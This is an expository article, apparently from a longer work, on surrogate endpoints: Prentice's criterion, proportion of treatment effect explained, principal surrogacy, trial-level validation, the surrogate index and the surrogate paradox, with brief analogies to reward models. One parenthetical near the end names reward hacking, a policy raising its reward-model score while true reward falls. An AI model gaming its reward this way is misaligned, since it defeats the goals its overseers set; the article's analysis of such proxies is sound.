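| All patients | 170 of 1,000 (17%) | 110 of 1,000 (11%) | 170 of 1,000 (17%) |

The criterion holds for the drug without side effects. Patients with low cholesterol have a 5% risk whether they took the drug or the placebo, and patients with high cholesterol have a 20% risk either way. The drug prevents heart attacks only by moving 400 patients from the high group to the low group.

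The other drug lowers cholesterol just as much, but it also adds six percentage points to everyone's risk by another route, which exactly cancels the benefit. The criterion fails because patients with the same cholesterol have different risks in the two arms. A trial that measured only cholesterol would get identical results for the two drugs. Cholesterol still predicts heart attacks among patients on the second drug (11% against 26%), so a correlation within that group would not reveal the problem.

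The link between the criterion and the definition comes from splitting the overall risk by surrogate value:

$$P(T = 1 \mid Z) = \sum_s P(T = 1 \mid S = s, Z)\; P(S = s \mid Z).$$

If the criterion holds, the first factor is the same in both arms. If the treatment also leaves the surrogate unchanged, the second factor is the same too, and so is the outcome. Any treatment that affects the outcome must therefore also affect the surrogate.

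The reverse doesn't quite follow, because changes in the surrogate can cancel out. Buyse and Molenberghs construct a trial in which the surrogate has three levels, with a 20%, 50% and 80% risk of the bad outcome in both arms. The treatment moves 200 of 500 patients out of the middle level, 100 to the lower-risk level and 100 to the higher-risk one. The surrogate changes a lot, but 280 patients in each arm still have the bad outcome. All the statements about the surrogate are therefore true, but the definition fails. Prentice excludes such cases with an extra condition, which he expected to be harmless in most applications.

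The main criterion is harder to meet than it looks. Prentice discusses whether a diagnosis of advanced breast cancer could replace death from the disease as the outcome in screening trials. The definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough that all other breast cancers cause almost no deaths, but narrow enough that advanced cancers are equally deadly in screened and unscreened women. Broadening the definition to meet the first requirement makes the second harder to meet.

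Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about finding surrogates that met his standard. He cited the Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial, in which the treated group ended up with better blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking habits than the control group, but without the expected difference in deaths from heart disease.

The main criterion is also hard to confirm statistically, because researchers have to show that a difference is zero, and the most they can get from a trial is a failure to detect one. Buyse and Molenberghs illustrate the criteria with a trial of interferon in 190 patients losing their sight to macular degeneration. The surrogate was losing at least two lines on a vision chart by six months, and the true endpoint was losing at least three lines by one year. Interferon turned out to be harmful, since 54% of the patients who took it reached the true endpoint, against 38% on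 placebo. Among patients who had not lost two lines by six months, 9 of 40 on interferon and 9 of 65 on placebo reached the true endpoint. Among those who had, 38 of 47 on interferon and 30 of 38 on placebo reached it.

Buyse and Molenberghs count the main criterion as satisfied here because the remaining differences are not statistically significant. But 9 of 40 is 22.5% and 9 of 65 is 14%, and there are too few patients to rule out a sizable direct effect. A small trial makes a surrogate more likely to pass because real differences are less likely to reach significance. MacCormick, Czanner and Faragher (2015) observe in *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* that the criteria can expose a poor surrogate but can never truly validate a good one.

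### How much of the effect does the surrogate explain?

Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992), in *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases*, replaced the yes-or-no question with a quantity. Let $\beta$ be the treatment's effect on the true endpoint, and $\beta_S$ the effect that remains after adjusting for the surrogate, meaning after comparing patients with similar surrogate values. The proportion of the treatment effect explained is

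$$PE = 1 - \frac{\beta_S}{\beta}.$$

It equals 1 if adjustment removes the whole effect and 0 if adjustment makes no difference.

Freedman and colleagues calculated it for a trial of the cholesterol drug cholestyramine, which followed 3,806 men for an average of 7.4 years. The table shows how many men had a heart attack or died of heart disease after the first year.

| Cholesterol after one year (mg/dl) | Placebo | Cholestyramine |
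|---|---|---|
| Under 180 | 0 of 7 (0%) | 9 of 106 (8.5%) |
| 180–230 | 8 of 91 (8.8%) | 34 of 675 (5.0%) |
| 230–280 | 78 of 1,069 (7.3%) | 54 of 742 (7.3%) |
| 280–330 | 64 of 636 (10.1%) | 23 of 304 (7.6%) |
| Over 330 | 18 of 115 (15.7%) | 10 of 61 (16.4%) |
| All men | 168 of 1,918 (8.8%) | 130 of 1,888 (6.9%) |

The odds of a heart event were 130 to 1,758 on the drug and 168 to 1,750 on placebo. The ratio of the two is 0.77, and its logarithm is −0.261, which is the unadjusted effect. After adjustment for the five cholesterol groups, the effect shrinks to −0.131. So

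$$PE = 1 - \frac{-0.131}{-0.261} \approx 0.50.$$

The drug's effect on cholesterol seems to explain half of its effect on heart disease. But the 95% confidence interval for this proportion runs from 0.07 to 5.91, so the data are compatible with cholesterol explaining anywhere from almost none of the benefit to nearly six times the benefit.

The formula can give proportions above 1, such as 5.91, and below 0. If the side effect in the earlier drug example adds only three percentage points to the risk, and the change in cholesterol takes six off, the overall risk falls by three points, from 17% to 14%. Among patients with the same cholesterol, though, the drug *raises* the risk by three points, so the proportion explained is 1 − (3/−3) = 2. If the side effect adds nine points, the drug raises the overall risk by three points, and the proportion explained is 1 − 9/3 = −2. If it adds exactly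 six points, the drug has no overall effect, and the formula divides by zero.

For continuous measurements, the formula in Molenberghs (2022), in *The Statistical Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, comes down to

$$PE = \frac{\alpha\,\gamma}{\beta},$$

where $\alpha$ is the treatment's effect on the surrogate and $\gamma$ is how much the true endpoint rises with each unit of the surrogate among patients on the same treatment. Nothing forces $\alpha\gamma$ to be smaller than $\beta$ or to have the same sign, so this is not really a proportion. When the treatment has little effect on the true endpoint, $\beta$ is close to zero and small errors in it change the result enormously. Molenberghs reports a proportion of 1.34 for a surrogate in advanced ovarian cancer, and one of −0.94 with an infinitely wide confidence interval in schizophrenia. For advanced colorectal cancer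 he gives 0.51, with an interval from −4.97 to 5.99. The treatment in that case had no detectable effect on survival, so there was nothing to explain.

Freedman and colleagues calculated how large a treatment effect has to be for the method to work. Suppose the surrogate truly explains the whole treatment effect, and the adjusted and unadjusted estimates are as closely correlated as in the cholestyramine trial. If the effect is twice its standard error, the trial has a 39% chance of showing that the surrogate explains at least half of it. At four standard errors, that chance rises to 92%, but the chance of showing that the surrogate explains at least three-quarters is still only 25%. The effect of cholestyramine was about 2.1 standard errors. Since standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, reaching four standard errors would have required roughly 13,000 men instead of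 3,806.

Even with more patients, a single cholesterol reading would only partly capture what the drug did to a person's cholesterol, which varies from one measurement to the next. Adjusting for that reading would therefore leave some of the drug's effect on the true outcome unexplained, even if cholesterol were a perfect surrogate. The share of the effect explained also depends on the scale. If adjustment reduces an odds ratio from 7.4 to 2.7, the surrogate explains 50% of the effect measured by the log odds ratio, but 73% measured by how far the odds ratio exceeds 1.

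### The surrogate is measured after treatment

So far, "adjusting for the surrogate" has meant comparing treated and untreated patients who have the same surrogate value. This comparison has a more serious problem than imprecision. Random assignment makes the two arms of a trial alike at the start, but the treatment then changes the surrogate, so patients with low cholesterol on a drug may be quite different people from patients with low cholesterol on a placebo.

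Suppose half of all patients are physically fit. Fit patients have low cholesterol whether or not they take a drug, and on placebo 4% of them have a heart attack. Unfit patients on placebo have high cholesterol, and 20% of them have a heart attack. The next table shows heart attacks per 1,000 patients on placebo and on three drugs that each lower cholesterol in half of the unfit patients.

| What the patient's cholesterol would be | Patients | Placebo | Drug A | Drug B | Drug C |
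|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low on either (fit) | 500 | 20 | 20 | 5 | 20 |
| High on placebo, low on the drug | 250 | 50 | 50 | 25 | 10 |
| High on either | 250 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 1,000 | 120 | 120 | 80 | 80 |

Drug A has no effect on any patient's risk of a heart attack. But researchers can't see the rows of this table, because they observe each patient's cholesterol under only one treatment. On placebo, 500 patients have low cholesterol, all of them fit, and 20 (4%) have heart attacks. On drug A, 750 patients have low cholesterol, and 70 (9.3%) have heart attacks. After adjustment for cholesterol, the drug appears to more than double the risk in this group, but only because it moved 250 unfit patients into the group.

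The same bias hides a real effect of drug B. Heart attacks occur in 30 of the 750 patients with low cholesterol (4%) and 50 of the 250 with high cholesterol (20%), the same risks as on placebo. Prentice's main criterion therefore holds, and the proportion explained is 100%. Yet 15 of the 40 heart attacks that drug B prevents are among fit patients, whose cholesterol it didn't change. Some other action of the drug must have protected them. The adjusted comparison doesn't show this because the unfit patients who join the low-cholesterol group raise its average risk by as much as the protection lowers it.

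The problem here is that fitness affects both cholesterol and heart attacks. Adjusting for fitness as well would solve it in this example, but only if researchers knew about fitness and measured it. Randomizing the drug does not help, because it does not randomize cholesterol. Jiang, Yang and Ding (2022) state the general rule that a comparison at fixed values of an intermediate variable has no valid causal interpretation unless that variable is effectively random, given the treatment and the patient's measured characteristics.

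### Direct and indirect effects

One reply is to define the quantity of interest causally, before asking how to estimate it. Hsu, Kennedy and colleagues (2015), in *Surrogate Markers for Time-Varying Treatments and Outcomes*, explain the approach with potential outcomes, which are the results a patient would have under each treatment, including the ones the patient didn't get. Let $S_1$ and $S_0$ be a patient's surrogate values with and without the drug, and let $T_{z,s}$ be the outcome under treatment $z$ if the surrogate had the value $s$. The effect of the drug on this patient is then the sum of two parts:

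$$T_{1,S_1} - T_{0,S_0} = \underbrace{\big(T_{1,S_1} - T_{1,S_0}\big)}_{\text{indirect}} + \underbrace{\big(T_{1,S_0} - T_{0,S_0}\big)}_{\text{direct}}.$$

The indirect effect is the change in the outcome when the patient stays on the drug and only the surrogate changes. The direct effect is the change in the outcome when the patient gets the drug but the surrogate is held where it would have been without it. For a perfect surrogate in this sense, the direct effect is zero and the drug affects the outcome only through the surrogate.

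Both parts contain $T_{1,S_0}$, the outcome for someone who takes a cholesterol drug but whose cholesterol stays at its untreated level. No patient is in that situation if the drug works, so researchers have to estimate $T_{1,S_0}$ from other patients' outcomes. This requires that no unmeasured factor affects both the surrogate and the outcome, an assumption that fitness violates.

Taylor, Wang and Thiébaut (2005), in *Counterfactual Links to the Proportion of Treatment Effect Explained by a Surrogate*, show how little we can learn about these effects from a trial. They use a model by James Robins and Sander Greenland for the simplest case, in which the surrogate and the outcome each have only two values. The model sorts patients into 12 types by how they would respond to the drug and to a direct change in the surrogate. The shares of the types add up to 1, which leaves 11 unknowns, but the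 trial can estimate only six probabilities.

Closing the gap requires four of what Robins and Greenland call exchangeability assumptions. Taylor and colleagues illustrate one with HIV treatment, where the surrogate is a rise in the number of CD4 immune cells. The assumption is that if another agent had raised the count of patients whose count fell on a new drug, they would have survived at the same rate as patients whose count rose on the new drug alone. If all four assumptions hold, a version of the proportion explained equals the share of the effect that goes through the surrogate, but the trial's data cannot confirm them. In simulations, Taylor and colleagues found that observable constraints did very little to bring the two quantities closer together.

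A separate experiment that changed the surrogate by other means would help. But most treatments affect many things at once, and few surrogates can be changed in isolation.

### Principal surrogacy

To avoid hypothetical changes to the surrogate, Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin proposed in 2002 that researchers group patients by the pair $(S_0, S_1)$, the surrogate values they would have without and with the treatment. These groups, called principal strata, are the rows of the fitness table. Since the pair describes both possibilities, it doesn't depend on whether the patient actually gets the treatment. Comparing treated and untreated patients within a row is therefore as fair as comparing the two arms of the trial.

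A measurement is a principal surrogate if the treatment has no effect on the outcome among patients whose surrogate it would not change:

$$P(T_1 = 1 \mid S_0 = S_1 = s) = P(T_0 = 1 \mid S_0 = S_1 = s) \quad \text{for every } s.$$

Here $T_1$ and $T_0$ are a patient's outcomes with and without the treatment. Gilbert and Hudgens, in *Evaluating Causal Effect Predictiveness of Candidate Surrogate Endpoints* (2008), call this property causal necessity, because an effect on the surrogate is necessary for an effect on the outcome. They also require causal sufficiency, which means that the treatment must change the outcome among patients in whom it changes the surrogate enough. Drug A meets the necessity requirement, since it prevents no heart attacks in any row, but not the sufficiency requirement.

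Cholesterol is a principal surrogate for drug C, which prevents heart attacks only in the 250 patients whose cholesterol it lowers. It is not one for drug B, which prevents 15 heart attacks among patients whose cholesterol stays low. Yet the two drugs produce identical trial data. On either drug, heart attacks occur in 30 of the 750 patients with low cholesterol and 50 of the 250 with high cholesterol. Repeating the trial with a million patients would not distinguish the drugs, because they differ in which low-cholesterol patients would have had high cholesterol on placebo.

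Researchers can sometimes get around this with additional information. Gilbert and Hudgens study trials of HIV vaccines, where the surrogate is an immune response to HIV. Almost nobody on placebo has such a response, so $S_0$ is the same known value for nearly everyone. The remaining unknown is how strongly each placebo patient would have responded to the vaccine. To estimate this, the researchers take a measurement before vaccination that predicts the immune response, learn the relation from vaccinated patients, and apply it to the placebo group. This requires that the measurement be unrelated to the risk of infection once the vaccine response is accounted for, which is again an assumption about unseen responses, although a more limited one. The method would be little help for cholesterol, which also varies among patients on placebo.

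A treatment need not work through a surrogate, even a principal surrogate. If drug C lowers cholesterol and also prevents blood clots, and only patients who absorb it well get either benefit, the clotting effect could account for all 40 prevented heart attacks. This would not affect predictions about drug C itself. But someone who used the result to approve a new drug that lowers cholesterol without affecting clots would approve a drug that prevents no heart attacks.

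### Causal effects and causal association

Marshall Joffe and Tom Greene sorted these approaches into two paradigms in a 2009 paper, which Hsu and colleagues, including Joffe, summarize. In the causal-effects paradigm, researchers combine the treatment's effect on the surrogate with the surrogate's effect on the outcome to predict the treatment's effect on the outcome. This paradigm includes Prentice's criterion, the proportion explained, and direct and indirect effects. In the causal-association paradigm, researchers ask whether the treatment's effect on the surrogate is associated with its effect on the outcome, whatever the mechanism. Principal surrogacy makes this comparison across groups of patients, and trial-level association makes it across many trials.

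Knowing the mechanism helps researchers judge whether a surrogate will still work with a new treatment, as the clotting drug example suggests. But many useful surrogates have no effect on the outcome themselves. Doctors monitor diabetes with hemoglobin A1C, a blood component that reflects recent blood sugar. Hsu and colleagues note that a treatment that lowered A1C without lowering blood sugar would benefit patients little or not at all. A1C is a proxy for blood sugar, which does affect the outcome, and the causal-association paradigm can handle such proxies without special treatment.

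Reward-distance scores are also proxies. It is more useful to ask whether reward models with better scores produce better policies, which is a question about association between effects. It makes little sense to ask how much of a reward model's effect on behavior passes through its score, because training uses the reward model itself, not its EPIC distance or ranking accuracy.

A single trial provides poor evidence of how a treatment's effect on the surrogate relates to its effect on the true outcome, because it shows each patient's surrogate and outcome under only one treatment. Random assignment allows unbiased estimates of the treatment's *average* effects on the surrogate and the outcome, but that is only one pair of numbers, and estimating the relation takes many pairs.

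## Why are surrogates tested across many trials?

Suppose a drug lowers cholesterol by 20 mg/dl in a trial and prevents 10 heart attacks per 1,000 patients. This trial alone isn't enough to predict how many heart attacks a new drug would prevent if it lowered cholesterol by 40 mg/dl. The simplest prediction is 20, which assumes that the benefit is proportional to the drop in cholesterol. But drugs of this type might prevent about 10 however much they lower cholesterol, or the first drug's benefit might have come from some other action. On a graph of heart attacks prevented against cholesterol reduction, the trial is a single point, and many lines pass through it. Enrolling more patients would locate the point more precisely but wouldn't rule out any of the lines.

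Buyse and Molenberghs proposed two measures for a single trial. The relative effect is the ratio behind the prediction above, the treatment's effect on the true endpoint divided by its effect on the surrogate:

$$RE = \frac{\beta}{\alpha}.$$

The adjusted association measures how closely the surrogate and the true endpoint are related among patients on the same treatment. For continuous measurements, it is a correlation, $\rho$. If both endpoints have the same variance among these patients, the proportion explained equals $\rho / RE$, so it combines a property of the patients with a property of the treatment.

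In the macular degeneration trial, interferon multiplied the odds of losing two lines of vision by six months by 2.01, and the odds of losing three lines by one year by 1.93. The relative effect is the ratio of the logarithms, 0.66/0.70 = 0.94. This estimate makes the two effects nearly equal, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.20 to 3.15. The adjusted association is clearly strong in the same 190 patients. Among patients on the same treatment, those who had lost two lines by six months had 18.5 times the odds of losing three by one year (95% interval 8.9 to 38.8). Every patient adds information about the association, whereas the relative effect depends on the differences between the two arms, which were small compared with the differences among patients.

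With ten times as many patients, the interval for the relative effect would have narrowed to between 0.73 and 1.20, but it would still apply only to interferon.

### Individual-level and trial-level association

Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, extended both measures to many trials with a two-stage model. In the first stage, they estimate the treatment's effects separately in each trial $i$:

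$$S_{ij} = \mu_{Si} + \alpha_i Z_{ij} + \varepsilon_{Sij}, \qquad T_{ij} = \mu_{Ti} + \beta_i Z_{ij} + \varepsilon_{Tij}.$$

$Z_{ij}$ is 1 if patient $j$ received the treatment and 0 otherwise, and the two $\mu$ terms are the average surrogate and outcome without treatment. The $\varepsilon$ terms are the differences between the patient's surrogate and outcome and the averages for the patient's arm of the trial. In the second stage, the researchers treat each pair $(\alpha_i, \beta_i)$ as one data point and estimate how well the effect on the surrogate predicts the effect on the outcome.

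Each stage has its own $R^2$, the share of the variation in one quantity that a linear prediction from another accounts for:

$$R^2_{\text{indiv}} = \operatorname{corr}(\varepsilon_S, \varepsilon_T)^2, \qquad R^2_{\text{trial}} = \operatorname{corr}(\alpha_i, \beta_i)^2.$$

(A fuller version of the trial-level value also uses $\mu_{Si}$ for the prediction.) The individual-level and trial-level values can be very different. Suppose five trials each compare one drug with a placebo, and the outcome is how much plaque has narrowed the patients' arteries, in percentage points. In every arm of every trial, an extra 10 mg/dl of cholesterol goes with one more point of narrowing, and cholesterol accounts for 90% of the variation in narrowing among patients, so the individual-level $R^2$ is 0.9. But the drugs also affect the arteries in ways that don't involve cholesterol.

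| Drug | Cholesterol lowered by (mg/dl) | Narrowing prevented through cholesterol | Prevented by other routes | Prevented in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 20 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| C | 30 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| D | 40 | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| E | 50 | 5 | −1 | 4 |

The correlation between the second column and the last is 0.3, so the trial-level $R^2$ is only 0.09. Drug D lowers cholesterol four times as much as drug A but prevents less narrowing. The individual-level value doesn't reflect this because a drug's other effects shift everyone who takes it by the same amount, which leaves the comparison among those patients unchanged.

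Conversely, a single noisy cholesterol reading may predict each patient's outcome poorly, while the drug's average effect on cholesterol still predicts its average effect on the outcome well, because the noise averages out over hundreds of patients. The trial-level value is the one that matters for deciding whether an easier measurement can replace a full experiment, with drugs or with reward models. Buyse and colleagues still ask for both values to be close to 1, and they take a high individual-level value as a sign that the endpoints are causally linked. That inference seems too strong, since fitness could produce the same association by separately lowering cholesterol and protecting the heart.

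They applied the model to 1,194 patients with advanced ovarian cancer, using the time until the disease progressed as a surrogate for survival. The data came from only four trials, too few for the method, so they treated each hospital in the two larger trials as a separate trial. This gave 50 units of 2 to 274 patients each. The individual-level $R^2$ was 0.89 and the trial-level $R^2$ was 0.94. For the macular degeneration trial, which they split into 36 centers, the values were 0.48 and 0.69. They concluded that vision at six months is not a reliable surrogate for vision at one year.

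Hospitals are a poor substitute for trials, though, because they all compared the same two treatments. Many of the differences between their results must be due to chance, and chance affects both endpoints together. If the healthier patients at one hospital happen to get the new treatment, both progression and survival will look better there. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, describes a demonstration in which who counts as treated in past experiments is randomly reshuffled, so that no treatment has any effect. The estimated effects will still correlate strongly across experiments if the two measurements correlate among individuals. In the artery example, a naive regression across many trials of useless drugs would give a trial-level $R^2$ of about 0.9.

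Larger experiments reduce this bias. Another remedy is to split each experiment's participants at random and estimate the effect on the surrogate from one half and on the outcome from the other, so that the chance errors are unrelated. A statistical model can also estimate the chance variation and separate it out. When Buyse and colleagues used such a model for ovarian cancer, the trial-level $R^2$ was still 0.95, but its standard error rose from 0.017 to 0.098.

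### How large an effect on the surrogate is enough?

A trial-level $R^2$ doesn't tell a doctor what to conclude from a new drug's effect on cholesterol. The surrogate threshold effect does. It is the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a non-zero effect on the true endpoint. Suppose eight trials of different drugs gave these results:

| Cholesterol lowered by (mg/dl) | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
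|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attacks prevented per 1,000 patients | 8 | 7 | 12 | 23 | 22 | 33 | 38 | 37 |

The best-fitting line is $\beta = 0.5\,\alpha$, with an $R^2$ of 0.94. For a new drug that lowers cholesterol by $\alpha$, the 95% prediction interval is

$$0.5\,\alpha \;\pm\; 2.45 \times 3.46 \times \sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{8} + \frac{(\alpha - 45)^2}{4200}}.$$

Here 3.46 is the typical distance of a trial from the line, and 2.45 is the multiplier for a 95% interval with eight trials. The terms after the 1 under the square root account for uncertainty about the line itself, which grows as a drug's effect gets further from the average of 45.

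A drug that lowers cholesterol by 30 mg/dl should prevent 15 heart attacks, with an interval from 6 to 24. A drug that lowers it by 15 mg/dl should prevent 7.5, but the interval runs from −2 to 17, so the drug might do harm. The lower limit crosses zero at a reduction of about 19 mg/dl, which is called the surrogate threshold effect. If the trials lay three times as far from the same line, $R^2$ would fall to 0.62 and the threshold would rise to 54 mg/dl, a reduction that only three of the eight drugs achieved.

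This calculation treats the new drug's effect on cholesterol as known, but the trial only estimates it, so the whole confidence interval should lie beyond the threshold. Crossing the threshold also predicts only some benefit, which may be too small to justify the drug's price or side effects.

*Surrogate endpoints for overall survival in chemotherapy and radiotherapy trials* (Mauguen et al., 2013) calculated all three values for lung cancer from individual records of 15,071 patients in 60 randomized trials. In 17 trials that compared chemotherapy after surgery with no chemotherapy, the candidate surrogate was disease-free survival, the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies. Its individual-level $R^2$ was 0.83 and its trial-level $R^2$ was 0.92 (confidence interval 0.88 to 0.95). The threshold was a hazard ratio of 0.88, meaning that relapses and deaths occur at 88% of the rate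 in the control group. If a new trial's confidence interval for this ratio lies entirely below 0.88, the model predicts that the treatment prolongs survival.

They also left out each trial in turn, fitted the line to the others and predicted the missing result. Across all the treatment comparisons in the study, the observed effect on survival fell within the 95% prediction interval in 62 of 65 cases, close to the expected rate. This is strong evidence, although the two endpoints are bound to agree to some extent because a death without a relapse counts as an event for both. In the trials that compared modified with standard radiotherapy, another surrogate, the time until the cancer grew or returned near its original site, had a higher $R^2$ at the trial level (0.95) than at the individual level (0.61).

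### Cut-offs and levels of evidence

IQWiG, the German institute that assesses the benefits of medical treatments, has published numerical cut-offs for judging surrogates, which Kemp and Prasad (2017) summarize in *Surrogate endpoints in oncology*. A surrogate is valid if the lower limit of the 95% confidence interval for the correlation $R$ between treatment effects is at least 0.85, which corresponds to an $R^2$ of 0.72. It is invalid if the upper limit is 0.7 or less, an $R^2$ of 0.49. Otherwise, its validity is unclear. Disease-free survival in the 17 lung cancer trials easily meets the cut-off for validity, since the lower limit of 0.88 for $R^2$ corresponds to a correlation of 0.94.

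Kemp and Prasad call the cut-offs arbitrary but useful as a rule of thumb. Other researchers use different ones. Belin, Tan and colleagues (2020) accepted a trial-level $R^2$ of 0.6 or more in their review of 91 studies, *Progression-free survival as a surrogate for overall survival in oncology trials*. $R^2$ also depends on how widely the treatments' effects vary, which is a problem for any fixed cut-off. If the eight cholesterol drugs had covered half the range of effects, with the same slope and the same scatter around the line, $R^2$ would have been 0.78 instead of 0.94, even though predictions within that range would have been about as accurate.

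The surrogate threshold effect avoids this problem because it is expressed in the units of the treatment effect. Kemp and Prasad object that researchers may try many thresholds until one predicts survival by chance. This is a fair criticism of an open-ended search, but it doesn't apply when the threshold follows from a regression specified in advance, as in the lung cancer study.

Few surrogates meet the German standard. Kemp and Prasad cite a review of 65 pairings of a cancer surrogate with survival, in which only 15 had a correlation of at least 0.85, even though the reviewers applied this threshold to the estimate rather than to the lower limit of its confidence interval. Between 2009 and 2014, the US Food and Drug Administration approved drugs for 55 cancer uses on the basis of surrogates, and 36 of these uses had no published trial-level validation. In Belin and colleagues' review, 47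 validation studies endorsed progression-free survival as a surrogate, but 15 of them reported no quantitative result in its favor.

Agencies that decide whether to pay for treatments often sort the evidence into three levels, using what health economists call the Ciani framework.

| Level | Evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (weakest) | A plausible biological link | Cholesterol contributes to the plaque that blocks arteries |
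| 2 | An association among patients | People with higher cholesterol have more heart attacks |
| 1 (strongest) | An association between treatment effects in randomized trials | Drugs that lower cholesterol more also prevent more heart attacks |

A high individual-level $R^2$ reaches only level 2. For level 1, *Informed decision-making* (Weir and Taylor, 2022) adds the condition that the trials should concern the same disease, stage of treatment, class of treatment and comparison treatment as the new use, or the evidence may not qualify. For example, lowering LDL cholesterol is a valid surrogate for statins but seems less predictive for fibrates, another class of drugs that act on blood fats (Taylor, Heerspink and colleagues, 2025, *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments*). The same paper reports that payers have no international consensus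 on how strong an association is enough.

### The surrogate index and 200 Netflix experiments

One short-term measurement may miss part of what a treatment does, so economists have tried to combine several. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, use two datasets. An experiment records who received the treatment and their short-term outcomes, and a separate set of observational data records short-term outcomes together with the long-term outcome $Y$. The surrogate index is the long-term outcome that the observational data predict for someone with short-term outcomes $s$ and background characteristics $x$:

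$$\mu(s, x) = \mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid S = s,\, X = x\,].$$

The treatment's estimated long-term effect is its effect on this index. For example, suppose smaller classes raise mathematics scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. In other data, the graduation rate is 0.5 percentage points higher for each additional point in mathematics and 0.3 percentage points higher for each additional point in reading. The predicted effect on the graduation rate is 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.3 = 2.6 percentage points.

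The estimate is correct if we assume that treatment is effectively random in the experiment, that the short-term outcomes meet Prentice's main criterion, and that the relation between short-term and long-term outcomes is the same in both datasets. The second assumption fails if the treatment directly affects the long-term outcome. It also fails if a hidden trait affects both the short-term and the long-term outcome, and more observational data doesn't fix this. Sigerson and colleagues give free time as an example, since people with more of it use a platform more this week and are also more likely to stay.

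Athey and colleagues tested the index on a job-training program at four sites in California. They set aside the long-term results from Riverside and built the index from the other three sites, without using information on who had received training there. With only the first six quarters of employment data, the index came close to the program's measured effect on average employment over nine years, with a standard error 35% smaller. This is only one successful prediction, and Prentice's criterion can't be tested with the two datasets alone, so the researchers propose a "library" of indices that have already matched long-term results in several studies.

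Online companies can run this kind of check on a much larger scale. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) examined randomized experiments at Netflix that compared 1,098 new versions of its personalization algorithms with existing ones. The true endpoint was a measure of user behavior averaged over 63 days. The surrogate index predicted this average from the same measure on each of the first 14 days, with weights learned either from the same users before the test or from a similar test. The paper then compared the decisions a team would have made on day 14 with those it would have made on day 63.

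The two methods led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. That is less impressive than it sounds, because 79% of the 63-day results were not statistically significant, so someone who always predicted "no significant effect" would also have been right most of the time. (The reported figures don't quite fit together either. The index found no significant effect in 86.5% of cases, which implies that the methods disagreed at least 7.5% of the time.)

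The results for launches are more informative. Of the changes that a team would have launched because they significantly improved the index, 79% also showed a significant improvement after 63 days. The index identified only 65% of the changes that the longer test would have supported, but no change that significantly improved the index turned out to be significantly harmful. Zhang and colleagues argue that the shorter test is still better, because a team could make up for the missed improvements by running about 53% more experiments, and two-week tests could allow up to four times as many.

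That argument is persuasive for a company choosing between recommendation algorithms, but it is weaker evidence for surrogates in general. The first 14 days make up 22% of the 63-day average, so the surrogate, unlike cholesterol, is part of the outcome it is used to predict. All the experiments also came from the same area of one product.

### What past trials can't cover

The first obstacle is usually a shortage of trials. The multiplier in the prediction interval is 2.45 with eight trials, 4.3 with four, and 12.7 with three, so with only three trials a surrogate needs an almost perfect record to predict anything. In simulations by Buyse and colleagues where effects differed only slightly between trials, the standard procedure for fitting their full model found a solution in 98% of runs with 50 trials, but in 44% of runs with ten. Even companies that run thousands of experiments a year run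 few long ones, yet a surrogate index learned only from experiments needs at least as many long experiments as it has components.

The available trials may also be a biased sample. Sigerson and colleagues report that teams usually end an experiment early if its effect is very large, whether good or bad. Long experiments therefore cover a narrow range of effects and include few obviously harmful changes. A company that relies on these experiments has to assume that the surrogate predicts harm as well as benefit.

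A surrogate succeeds more easily when the treatments are similar, but its success is then weaker evidence that it will work for different treatments. Netflix knowingly accepted this limit in *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025), where its researchers chose 123 past tests because they resembled the future tests for which the company wanted a new short-term measure. Most participants in the workshop agreed that an index works well only within one class of experiments, and that one learned from changes to notifications could be very misleading for changes to ranking.

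A prediction interval applies to a new treatment only if that treatment could have come from the same population as the earlier ones. Mauguen and colleagues warn that their results for chemotherapy and radiotherapy don't automatically extend to targeted drugs, which act on particular features of a tumor. Immunotherapy, which works through the patient's immune system, raises the same problem for progression-free survival. Belin and colleagues note that the usual definition of progression is based on drugs that kill cells directly, so it may not capture what immunotherapy does to a tumor. They cite two reviews that found too little data to support using this surrogate for one major group of immunotherapy drugs.

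People may even design the new treatment to raise the surrogate because it predicted the outcome well in earlier trials. One participant in the workshop described a company that finds a correlation, across past experiments, between engagement after 7 days and engagement after 60. To raise the 7-day figure, a team could send every user a notification on the seventh day. Engagement would rise that day, but the past experiments would give no reason to expect a rise on day 60, because none of them had raised the 7-day figure in this way.

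## How do treatments improve a surrogate and harm the patient?

If the seventh-day notification annoyed enough people into leaving, the company would have improved its surrogate and lost users. Biostatisticians call the medical version of this the surrogate paradox. A treatment improves the surrogate, a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, and the treatment still makes the outcome worse. (The counterpart in reward learning is reward hacking, where a policy's reward model score rises while its true reward falls.)

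In *Criteria for surrogate end points*, Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) defined the paradox a little more narrowly, requiring the surrogate to have a positive *effect* on the true endpoint, so that raising it by some other means would help patients on average. Tyler VanderWeele showed in 2013 that a positive association doesn't guarantee the right direction for the treatment's effect on the true endpoint either. Most later work defines the paradox by association, since that is usually all researchers know about a surrogate.

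The criteria for a single trial don't exclude the paradox. Chen and colleagues showed that it can occur with surrogates that meet a statistical criterion, with principal surrogates, and even with "strong" surrogates, for which the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate. They proposed the term "consistent surrogate" for one where, if the treatment raises the surrogate and the surrogate benefits patients, the treatment doesn't harm patients on average.

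### Direct harm, confounding and non-transitivity

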